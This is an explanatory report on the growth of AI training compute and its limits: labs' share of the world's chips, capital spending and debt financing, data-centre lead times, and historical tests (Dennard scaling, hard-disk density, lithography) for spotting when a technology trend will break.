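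Longer runs can add little more growth. Extending a run from Llama 3.1 405B's 72 days to 8.6 months multiplies training compute by 3.6, and extending it to a full year multiplies it by 5. Either increase equals about one year of growth at the usual rate. If runs keep getting 40% longer each year, Epoch AI expects the largest ones to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will have to add chips 1.4 times as fast to keep training compute growing at the same rate. This limit doesn't affect the 6 GW forecast for 2030, which is based on a 216-day run.

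### How much of the world's compute do the leading laboratories use?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five laboratories used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. It expresses this as the number of H100 chips that would give the same peak speed.

| Laboratory | Estimate (million H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
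| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.6 | 0.55–0.7 |

Manufacturers had by then sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, but buyers need time to install them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the running capacity, or 38–51% with the Google and Meta laboratories included. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open models, image and video generators, scientific models and social media recommendation systems.

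OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Newer chips also do more per watt, so its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. The world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, and the rest of OpenAI's growth that year came from having a larger share of it.

Some of these gains are transfers, which give one company more compute without adding to the world's supply of chips. For example, in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

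### How soon the share runs out

A group of laboratories that grows faster than the world total will eventually, on paper, hold all of it:

years left = ln(1 / current share) / ln(laboratories' growth / world growth)

If a group has 25% of the world's chips, and its stock grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share grows 1.6-fold a year. That share would be 40% after one year, 64% after two and 102% after three, so the group could not keep growing this fast for three years.

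| Laboratories' growth per year | World growth per year | Years from 25% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| 4× | 2.1× | 2.2 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 7.6 |

The group's growth has to fall to the world rate before the date in the last column, since banks, drug companies and social networks won't give up all their chips. In the second row, counting from the end of 2025, that date is late 2028. Slowing from fourfold to 2.5-fold annual growth would cut the increase in compute over three years from 64-fold to about 16-fold.

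A laboratory can also make its training runs larger by reallocating the chips it already has. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, so moving everything to research would only double its research compute. But final training runs used a small part of research compute in 2024, and most of it went to experiments. By cutting back on experiments, a laboratory could make one run several times larger. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that shifting compute to training could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if growth in total compute slowed. But running fewer experiments could slow progress if, as Kaplan argues, experiments are a main source of it.

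### Spending, sales and installed chips

Forecasts of world AI capacity often mix three measures that grow at different rates.

| Measure | What it counts | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large cloud companies | Dollars spent on chips, buildings and equipment | 1.7× in 2025 |
| New capacity | Computing power of the AI chips sold in a period | about 2.5× since 2024 |
| Installed stock | Computing power of all chips bought so far | about 3× in 2025 |

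Computing power grows faster than spending because a dollar buys about 30% more of it each year. If spending grows 70% in a year, new capacity should therefore grow about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3).

The stock of computing power can grow faster than sales for several years because it started small. If the world buys 1 unit in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 6.25 in the third and 15.6 in the fourth, the stock grows from 1 to 3.5, then 9.75, then 25.4. Its annual growth slows from 3.5-fold to 2.8-fold to 2.6-fold, approaching the 2.5-fold growth of sales. So if sales keep growing at their current pace, 2.5-fold is a better estimate of the stock's annual growth over the next few years than the tripling of 2025.

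At 2.5-fold growth a year, new capacity doubles every nine months. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. At least one supplier is speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is about an eighth of all the capacity running at the end of 2025.

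### A trillion dollars a year

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

Both companies rent most of their chips, so the cloud companies have to buy them first. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will reach $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of this spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather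 than chips (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

TrendForce's figures imply that spending will grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power in 2027, new capacity would grow about 2.1-fold that year, slower than the recent rate of 2.5-fold. Higher memory prices would reduce that growth further.

Spending on this scale is also approaching the limits of what the economy can support. Epoch AI estimates that a trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output, and that the largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on capital projects. Once laboratories can't raise their share of the world's chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. Even doubling each year would turn $1.5 trillion in 2027 into $12 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be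 feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Companies that can't pay for data centres out of profits have to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of Google TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

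That promise makes borrowing cheaper. The largest part of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. Another $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres, and Google is backing part of the rent.

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project, and much of the lending came before its revenue jumped. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

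The same guarantees could spread losses if the boom ended. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major source of demand and owe money to Anthropic's lenders at the same time. The lenders could sell the racks, but probably at a low price, because other AI companies might be in trouble too. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others.

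According to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), large technology companies will more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027, and says these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

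Epoch AI and the Bank can both be right. Lenders are willing to finance growth now, but the more they lend, the more damage it would do if they stopped.

### Why new capacity arrives late

Money also takes longer to turn into working chips as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay at each scale of investment by a single laboratory:

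| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

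On average, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This slows growth if investors want to see the returns from one round of building before they pay for the next. If each round multiplies compute by ten, compute grows 3.2-fold a year with two-year rounds, 2.2-fold with three-year rounds and 1.8-fold with four-year rounds. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

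So far OpenAI has sped up instead, roughly tripling its spending on compute in 2026 from about $16 billion the year before. The forecast assumed investors would wait for results, and the loans to Anthropic show that many didn't. Builders can also build faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus 1. But lead times are already holding back some spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late delivering capacity.

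Long lead times also mean that supply can't respond to a sudden rise in demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, too fast for anyone to build a data centre in response. Customers bid for existing chips, and Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. If demand weakens, the same delay could lead to a glut, as it has in the memory industry.

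### Can revenue keep paying for growth?

Optimists can point to rising sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The two companies spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute, so their revenue now about covers that bill, but not salaries and other costs as well. The revenue total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

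Customers also seem to want more tokens than AI companies can supply. Token use is growing much faster than the capacity to generate tokens, so new chips are unlikely to sit idle for long. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic has lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times.

This is good evidence that spending can keep rising in 2027, but revenue growth will have to slow as well. If revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. The two companies nearly doubled their combined revenue in the first quarter and then took about four months to double it again, but You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to conclude much from the difference.

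Revenue also increases a laboratory's share of the world's chips more than it increases the total supply. A rich laboratory can outbid other users for chips this year, but a factory it pays for today may not produce any until 2030 or later. The share limit would therefore still apply by around the end of the decade, even if customers kept paying.

Reaching it would not stop growth altogether. In the example of yearly purchases above, if sales stayed at 6.25 units after the third year, the installed stock would still grow by 64% in the next year and 39% in the year after.

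## What signs come before a trend breaks?

Most forecasts for AI hardware assume that past growth rates will continue. Studies of many technologies show that this assumption usually works fairly well, and they give the typical size of its errors. But they can't show which trend is about to break. To predict that, a forecaster has to look at what produces the trend.

### What extrapolation can and cannot do

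In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, made the best forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but made such poor forecasts that they dropped it.

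The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too, so forecasting with both gives little protection against a surprise. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one law's forecast has a large error, the other's usually has a similar error in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such forecasts. They took 53 technologies with falling costs and treated each as a random walk with drift:

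log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

The average yearly change is the trend. The shocks never wear off, so one bad year raises the whole path that follows. Apart from a small correction for short records, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is:

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year and so dominates long forecasts.

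In their data, hard-disk prices fell by about 44% a year, with a K of 0.32 over 19 yearly changes. The formula then gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Typical error in the forecast price |
|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 2.2 |
| 10 | a factor of 3.5 |
| 20 | a factor of 7.8 |

Real errors were larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the ten-year figure to more than 5. Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improve fastest have the largest shocks, so a forecast for chips or memory is less certain than one for plastics.

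The model gives error bars but can't warn of a break, because its only input is past costs. Two technologies with the same price record get the same forecast, even if one of them is about to reach a physical limit. After a break, the slower years count as random bad luck in the model. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain clear breaks, but argue that breaks are too small and too rare to ruin forecasts in general. That is a good defence of extrapolation on average, but it doesn't help someone whose plans depend on one particular trend. Breaks may also matter over long periods, since progress in their data tended to be slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

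### Six tests that look behind the trend

A forecaster who knows how a technology works can check for six warning signs.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Non-scaling term | Does the equation behind the trend contain a term that stays the same while everything else shrinks or grows? |
| Finite gain | Can engineers repeat the improvement only a few more times? |
| Rising cost | Does each step cost more than the last? |
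| Missed targets | Do planners keep cutting their targets, or mark them as having no known solution? |
| Prices and lead times | Has a falling price started to rise, or have deliveries slowed? |
| Compensation | Does the total stay on trend only because one factor is making up for another? |

According to Semiconductor Digest, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore split the growth in components per chip into three parts in 1975: smaller features, larger chips and cleverer design. He thought the first two would continue. But designers were already packing circuits almost as tightly as they could, and he expected the gains from design to run out in four or five years. He therefore predicted that the number of components would go from doubling every year to doubling every two years. The Electrochemical Society calls this prediction extremely accurate.

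### Dennard scaling, seen from 2001

Four of the six tests would have given a warning about Dennard scaling by 2001. The thermal voltage, kT/q, does not shrink with the transistor, so leakage rises steeply as the threshold voltage falls. The gain from lowering the supply voltage was also limited. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) gives a supply of 1.1 volts for the fastest processors of 2001. Two more ideal cuts of 30% would have left about 0.54 volts, close to the threshold voltage.

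Planners had marked several targets red and had loosened some of them. *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology* (Arden, 2003) reproduces the roadmap's limits on leakage through the gate insulator of a fast processor, which rose from 15 amperes per square centimetre for 2001 to 4,000 for 2007. The plan to allow about 270 times as much leakage within six years was itself a warning sign.

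Published figures also showed that better cooling had been compensating for voltage that was falling too slowly. After five generations of voltage falling at the usual rate, its square is seven times what Dennard scaling requires.

The rising-cost test gives a mixed result. Each step required more power, but manufacturers were still cutting the cost per function by 25–30% a year, so chip prices showed no sign of the coming break.

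### The hard disk's turn

Hard disks fell off their own trend around 2010. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and engineers measure progress by density, the number of bits per square inch. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* described processor progress as slow by comparison, with disk density up from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. Lantz (2024), in *The Future of Tape*, shows what happened to the density of disks on sale:

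| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 55% |
| 1998–2002 | 108% |
| 2003–2009 | 39% |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6% |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% |

Two IBM researchers had explained the limit in 2000. To quadruple density, wrote Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, engineers halve every length, including the diameter of the grains. Each grain then has an eighth of its old volume. Its stability depends on this ratio:

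stability = energy needed to flip each unit of volume × volume of the grain / kT

Halving a magnetic grain in every dimension divides the energy needed to flip it by eight, but doesn't change kT, the energy of random heat. Grains hold their data very well if the ratio of the first energy to the second is above about 60. A grain that starts at 480 can therefore be halved once, which brings the ratio to 60. A second halving brings it to 7.5, and heat flips the grain almost at once.

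Engineers can use a material that is harder to flip, but then the write head must produce a stronger magnetic field. According to Lantz, heads have reached the limit of what known materials can produce. So disk makers need grains that are small for a clean signal, hard to flip for stability and easy to flip for writing, and they can't have all three.

Thompson and Best also estimated the limit. The best disks at the time held about 10 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch. They expected simple scaling to fail at about 40, and thought that design changes could raise this to 100–200. Perpendicular recording, which magnetises the grains upright instead of flat, might multiply that by another two to four, giving 200 to 800 gigabits. They expected growth to start levelling off within ten years. Lantz's growth rates imply a density of about 570 gigabits in 2009, so Thompson and Best were right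 about both the density and the date.

By 2009 the non-scaling term and the finite gain from perpendicular recording were both clear. Disk makers were also compensating by using up their laboratories' lead. Products improved by 39% a year from 2003 to 2009, while laboratory demonstrations improved by 34% a year from 2000 to 2008. We can't tell whether each step was costing more, because prices per bit were still falling quickly.

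In disk storage, targets and prices signaled the break only after it had happened. Floods in Thailand pushed up disk prices in 2011, and many people expected prices to soon resume falling 30–40% a year. DSHR's Blog (2013), which covers data storage, argued that the slowdown would last. Its author had forecast one before the floods. By 2013 both large disk makers cited by the blog were projecting improvement of about 20% a year. The blog warned that such projections tended to be optimistic, and density in fact grew only 7.6% a year.

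Someone relying on the trend line alone would have needed even longer. If yearly density figures were as noisy as disk prices, the shortfall would take about six years of slower growth to become twice as large as chance variation.

Disk makers then hid part of the slowdown from customers by putting more platters in each drive. Ordinary drives had room for only about five. Filling drives with helium reduced turbulence, which allowed thinner platters, so nine or ten could fit. Drive capacity kept rising, but each extra platter and head added to the cost, so the price per bit improved much less.

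### Trends that did not break

The tests also produce false alarms. The best-known ones concern optical lithography, the method of printing chips with light. The smallest feature that one exposure can print is:

feature size = k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens takes in, and optical techniques can reduce k to 0.25 at best. Byte's *limits of computing* (1997) reported that machines were moving from 365 nm light to 248 nm light, which could print features as small as about 100 nm. The formula gives 103 nm with k at 0.25 and an aperture of 0.6, which was typical of the time, so the estimate was sound for the equipment engineers could then buy.

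Engineers lowered the limit of optical lithography by changing the equipment. Using 193 nm light, with water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35, brings the limit down to 36 nm, and splitting a pattern over several exposures lowers it further. In 1994, Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* already described the technique's "unexpectedly long old age". Its intended successors struggled. According to SemiWiki, X-ray lithography rested mostly on the false assumption that optical lithography could not get below 250 nm, when it later reached the 14 nm generation. Forecasters had expected extreme ultraviolet light to take over at 45 nm, according to an abstract from EIPBN, a nanofabrication conference, but it entered mass production only around 2019, several generations later.

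Most of the tests would have given the same false alarms. Few shorter wavelengths of light were left to use, and Byte described each new light source as more exotic and expensive than the last. By 2001 chips had features smaller than the wavelength of the light that printed them, so optical tricks were needed to compensate. Arden's chart of the "Red Brick Wall" includes two measures of printing accuracy.

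There were similar warnings about Moore's law. The roadmap showed a wall in 2003–2005, gate insulators were very thin, and factories were getting more expensive. The first demonstration chips for each new memory generation were also getting 12% larger every year to help fit in 59% more bits. Transistors kept shrinking anyway, but clock speed stopped improving, as much the same evidence had suggested it would. A warning is therefore useful only if it specifies which quantity will stop improving.

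Companies can differ widely in judging when a technology is near its limit, as Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School showed in a 1992 study of disk-drive components. Drive makers had to decide when to replace ferrite heads with thin-film ones. Some switched because they thought ferrite was nearly exhausted, but they underestimated how much it could still improve. Others, including Hitachi and Fujitsu, kept refining ferrite heads and reached much higher recording densities before they switched.

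Prices can also mislead, because a rise alone doesn't show whether it will last. Nagy and colleagues noted that solar power had recently become more expensive because materials cost more, and that industry experts expected this to pass. The experts were right, but people who said the same about disks after the floods were wrong.

The table sets the two real breaks against these false alarms.

| Test | Dennard scaling, by 2001 | Disk density, by 2009 | False alarms |
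|---|---|---|---|
| Non-scaling term | Warning | Warning | 2: lithography, Moore's law |
| Finite gain | Warning | Warning | 3: lithography, Moore's law, ferrite heads |
| Rising cost | In watts only | Unclear | 2: lithography, Moore's law |
| Missed targets | Warning | None | 2: lithography, Moore's law |
| Prices and lead times | None | None | 1: solar power |
| Compensation | Warning | Warning | 2: lithography, Moore's law |

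These scores involve judgement, and a handful of famous cases can't give a reliable error rate. But the non-scaling test works much better if the forecaster counts only terms that engineers can't change. That rule excludes wavelength, which engineers can change by using a different lamp, and the insulator, which they can change by using a different material. It still counts kT, which is fixed at room temperature and caused both of the real breaks. The test would then have caught both breaks and raised no false alarms in the table.

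Thompson and Best relied on the same distinction when they derived a limit for disk density from thermodynamics. Earlier forecasters had relied on engineering limits, and predicted that density would stop at 2, 7 or 130 megabits per square inch. Thompson and Best called those predictions dismal failures. By 2000, disk density was nearly a hundred times the highest of them.

### Why knowing the limit is easier than knowing the date

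An expert usually calculates a limit by holding the rest of the design constant. Engineers then change the rest of the design. If their changes move the limit by some factor, the date moves by:

delay in years = ln(factor) / ln(yearly growth)

A fourfold error in estimating a technology's physical limit shifts the predicted date of reaching it by only three years if the technology grows 60% a year, as disk density did in the 1990s. At 6% a year, about the current growth rate of transistor density, the same error shifts the date by 24 years. So an expert can understand the physics of a slow trend as well as that of a fast one and still be wrong by decades about when the slow trend will end.

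Changes that move a limit are hard to foresee because they often look unattractive until the old method fails. By 2000, perpendicular recording had cost its supporters "millions of dollars and billions of yen", as Thompson and Best put it, and had produced mainly doctoral theses and technical papers. It was no better than ordinary recording at the densities of the day, and a company that switched would have lost time in a market where density doubled every 18 months. Perpendicular recording became the industry standard only once ordinary recording neared its limit.

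Other workarounds are known long before they are ready to use. Heat-assisted recording uses a laser to warm a spot on the disk for less than a nanosecond, which makes a hard material briefly easy to write on. This avoids the conflict between stability and writing, so even the limit set by thermal energy (kT) had a workaround. Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* dates the basic idea to a patent filed in 1954. Seagate began work in the late 1990s, showed a prototype in 2012 and had samples for selected customers to test in 2022. A forecaster in 2000 could have named the right solution and still missed its date by 15 years. Lantz says that Western Digital planned to introduce a rival technology, which uses microwaves, in 2019 but later stopped mentioning it.

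A late workaround doesn't necessarily restore the old trend. Khan (2025) estimates that disks could now store more than 1.5 trillion bits per square inch, and projects about 4 trillion in 2028, 6 trillion in 2032 and 10 trillion in 2040. Density would therefore grow by almost 40% a year until 2028, about 11% a year until 2032, and more slowly after that.

### Scoring a forecast from 2024

Epoch AI asked in 2024 what could limit the largest training run of 2030, and estimated how large a run each constraint would allow.

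| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that power would limit scaling first and chip supply second. It said that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were limiting chip production at the time, but expected manufacturers' expansion plans to provide enough chips by 2030.

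Two years later, packaging and HBM are still scarce, so the report identified the right bottlenecks. The world's AI computing capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI projected, but demand has grown even faster, so the shortages have continued.

The chip forecast also looks safe. Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for training in 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million for all uses by the end of 2025. If that total only doubled each year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and less than a sixth of those would be enough to meet the forecast.

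The claim that power would be the first constraint has mixed support so far. Late grid connections and equipment are holding back the industry as a whole, but the largest site has been growing faster than the 6 GW training run Epoch AI expected would require. For accelerator buyers in 2026, memory and packaging are tighter constraints than power. But the claim was about 2030, and power could still be the tightest constraint by then.

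The forecast's main weakness was its focus on training. Much of the new demand for memory comes from AI agents and reinforcement learning. In 2024, a forecaster could have known every supplier's expansion plans and still missed the memory shortage, because it came from a change in how developers used the chips.
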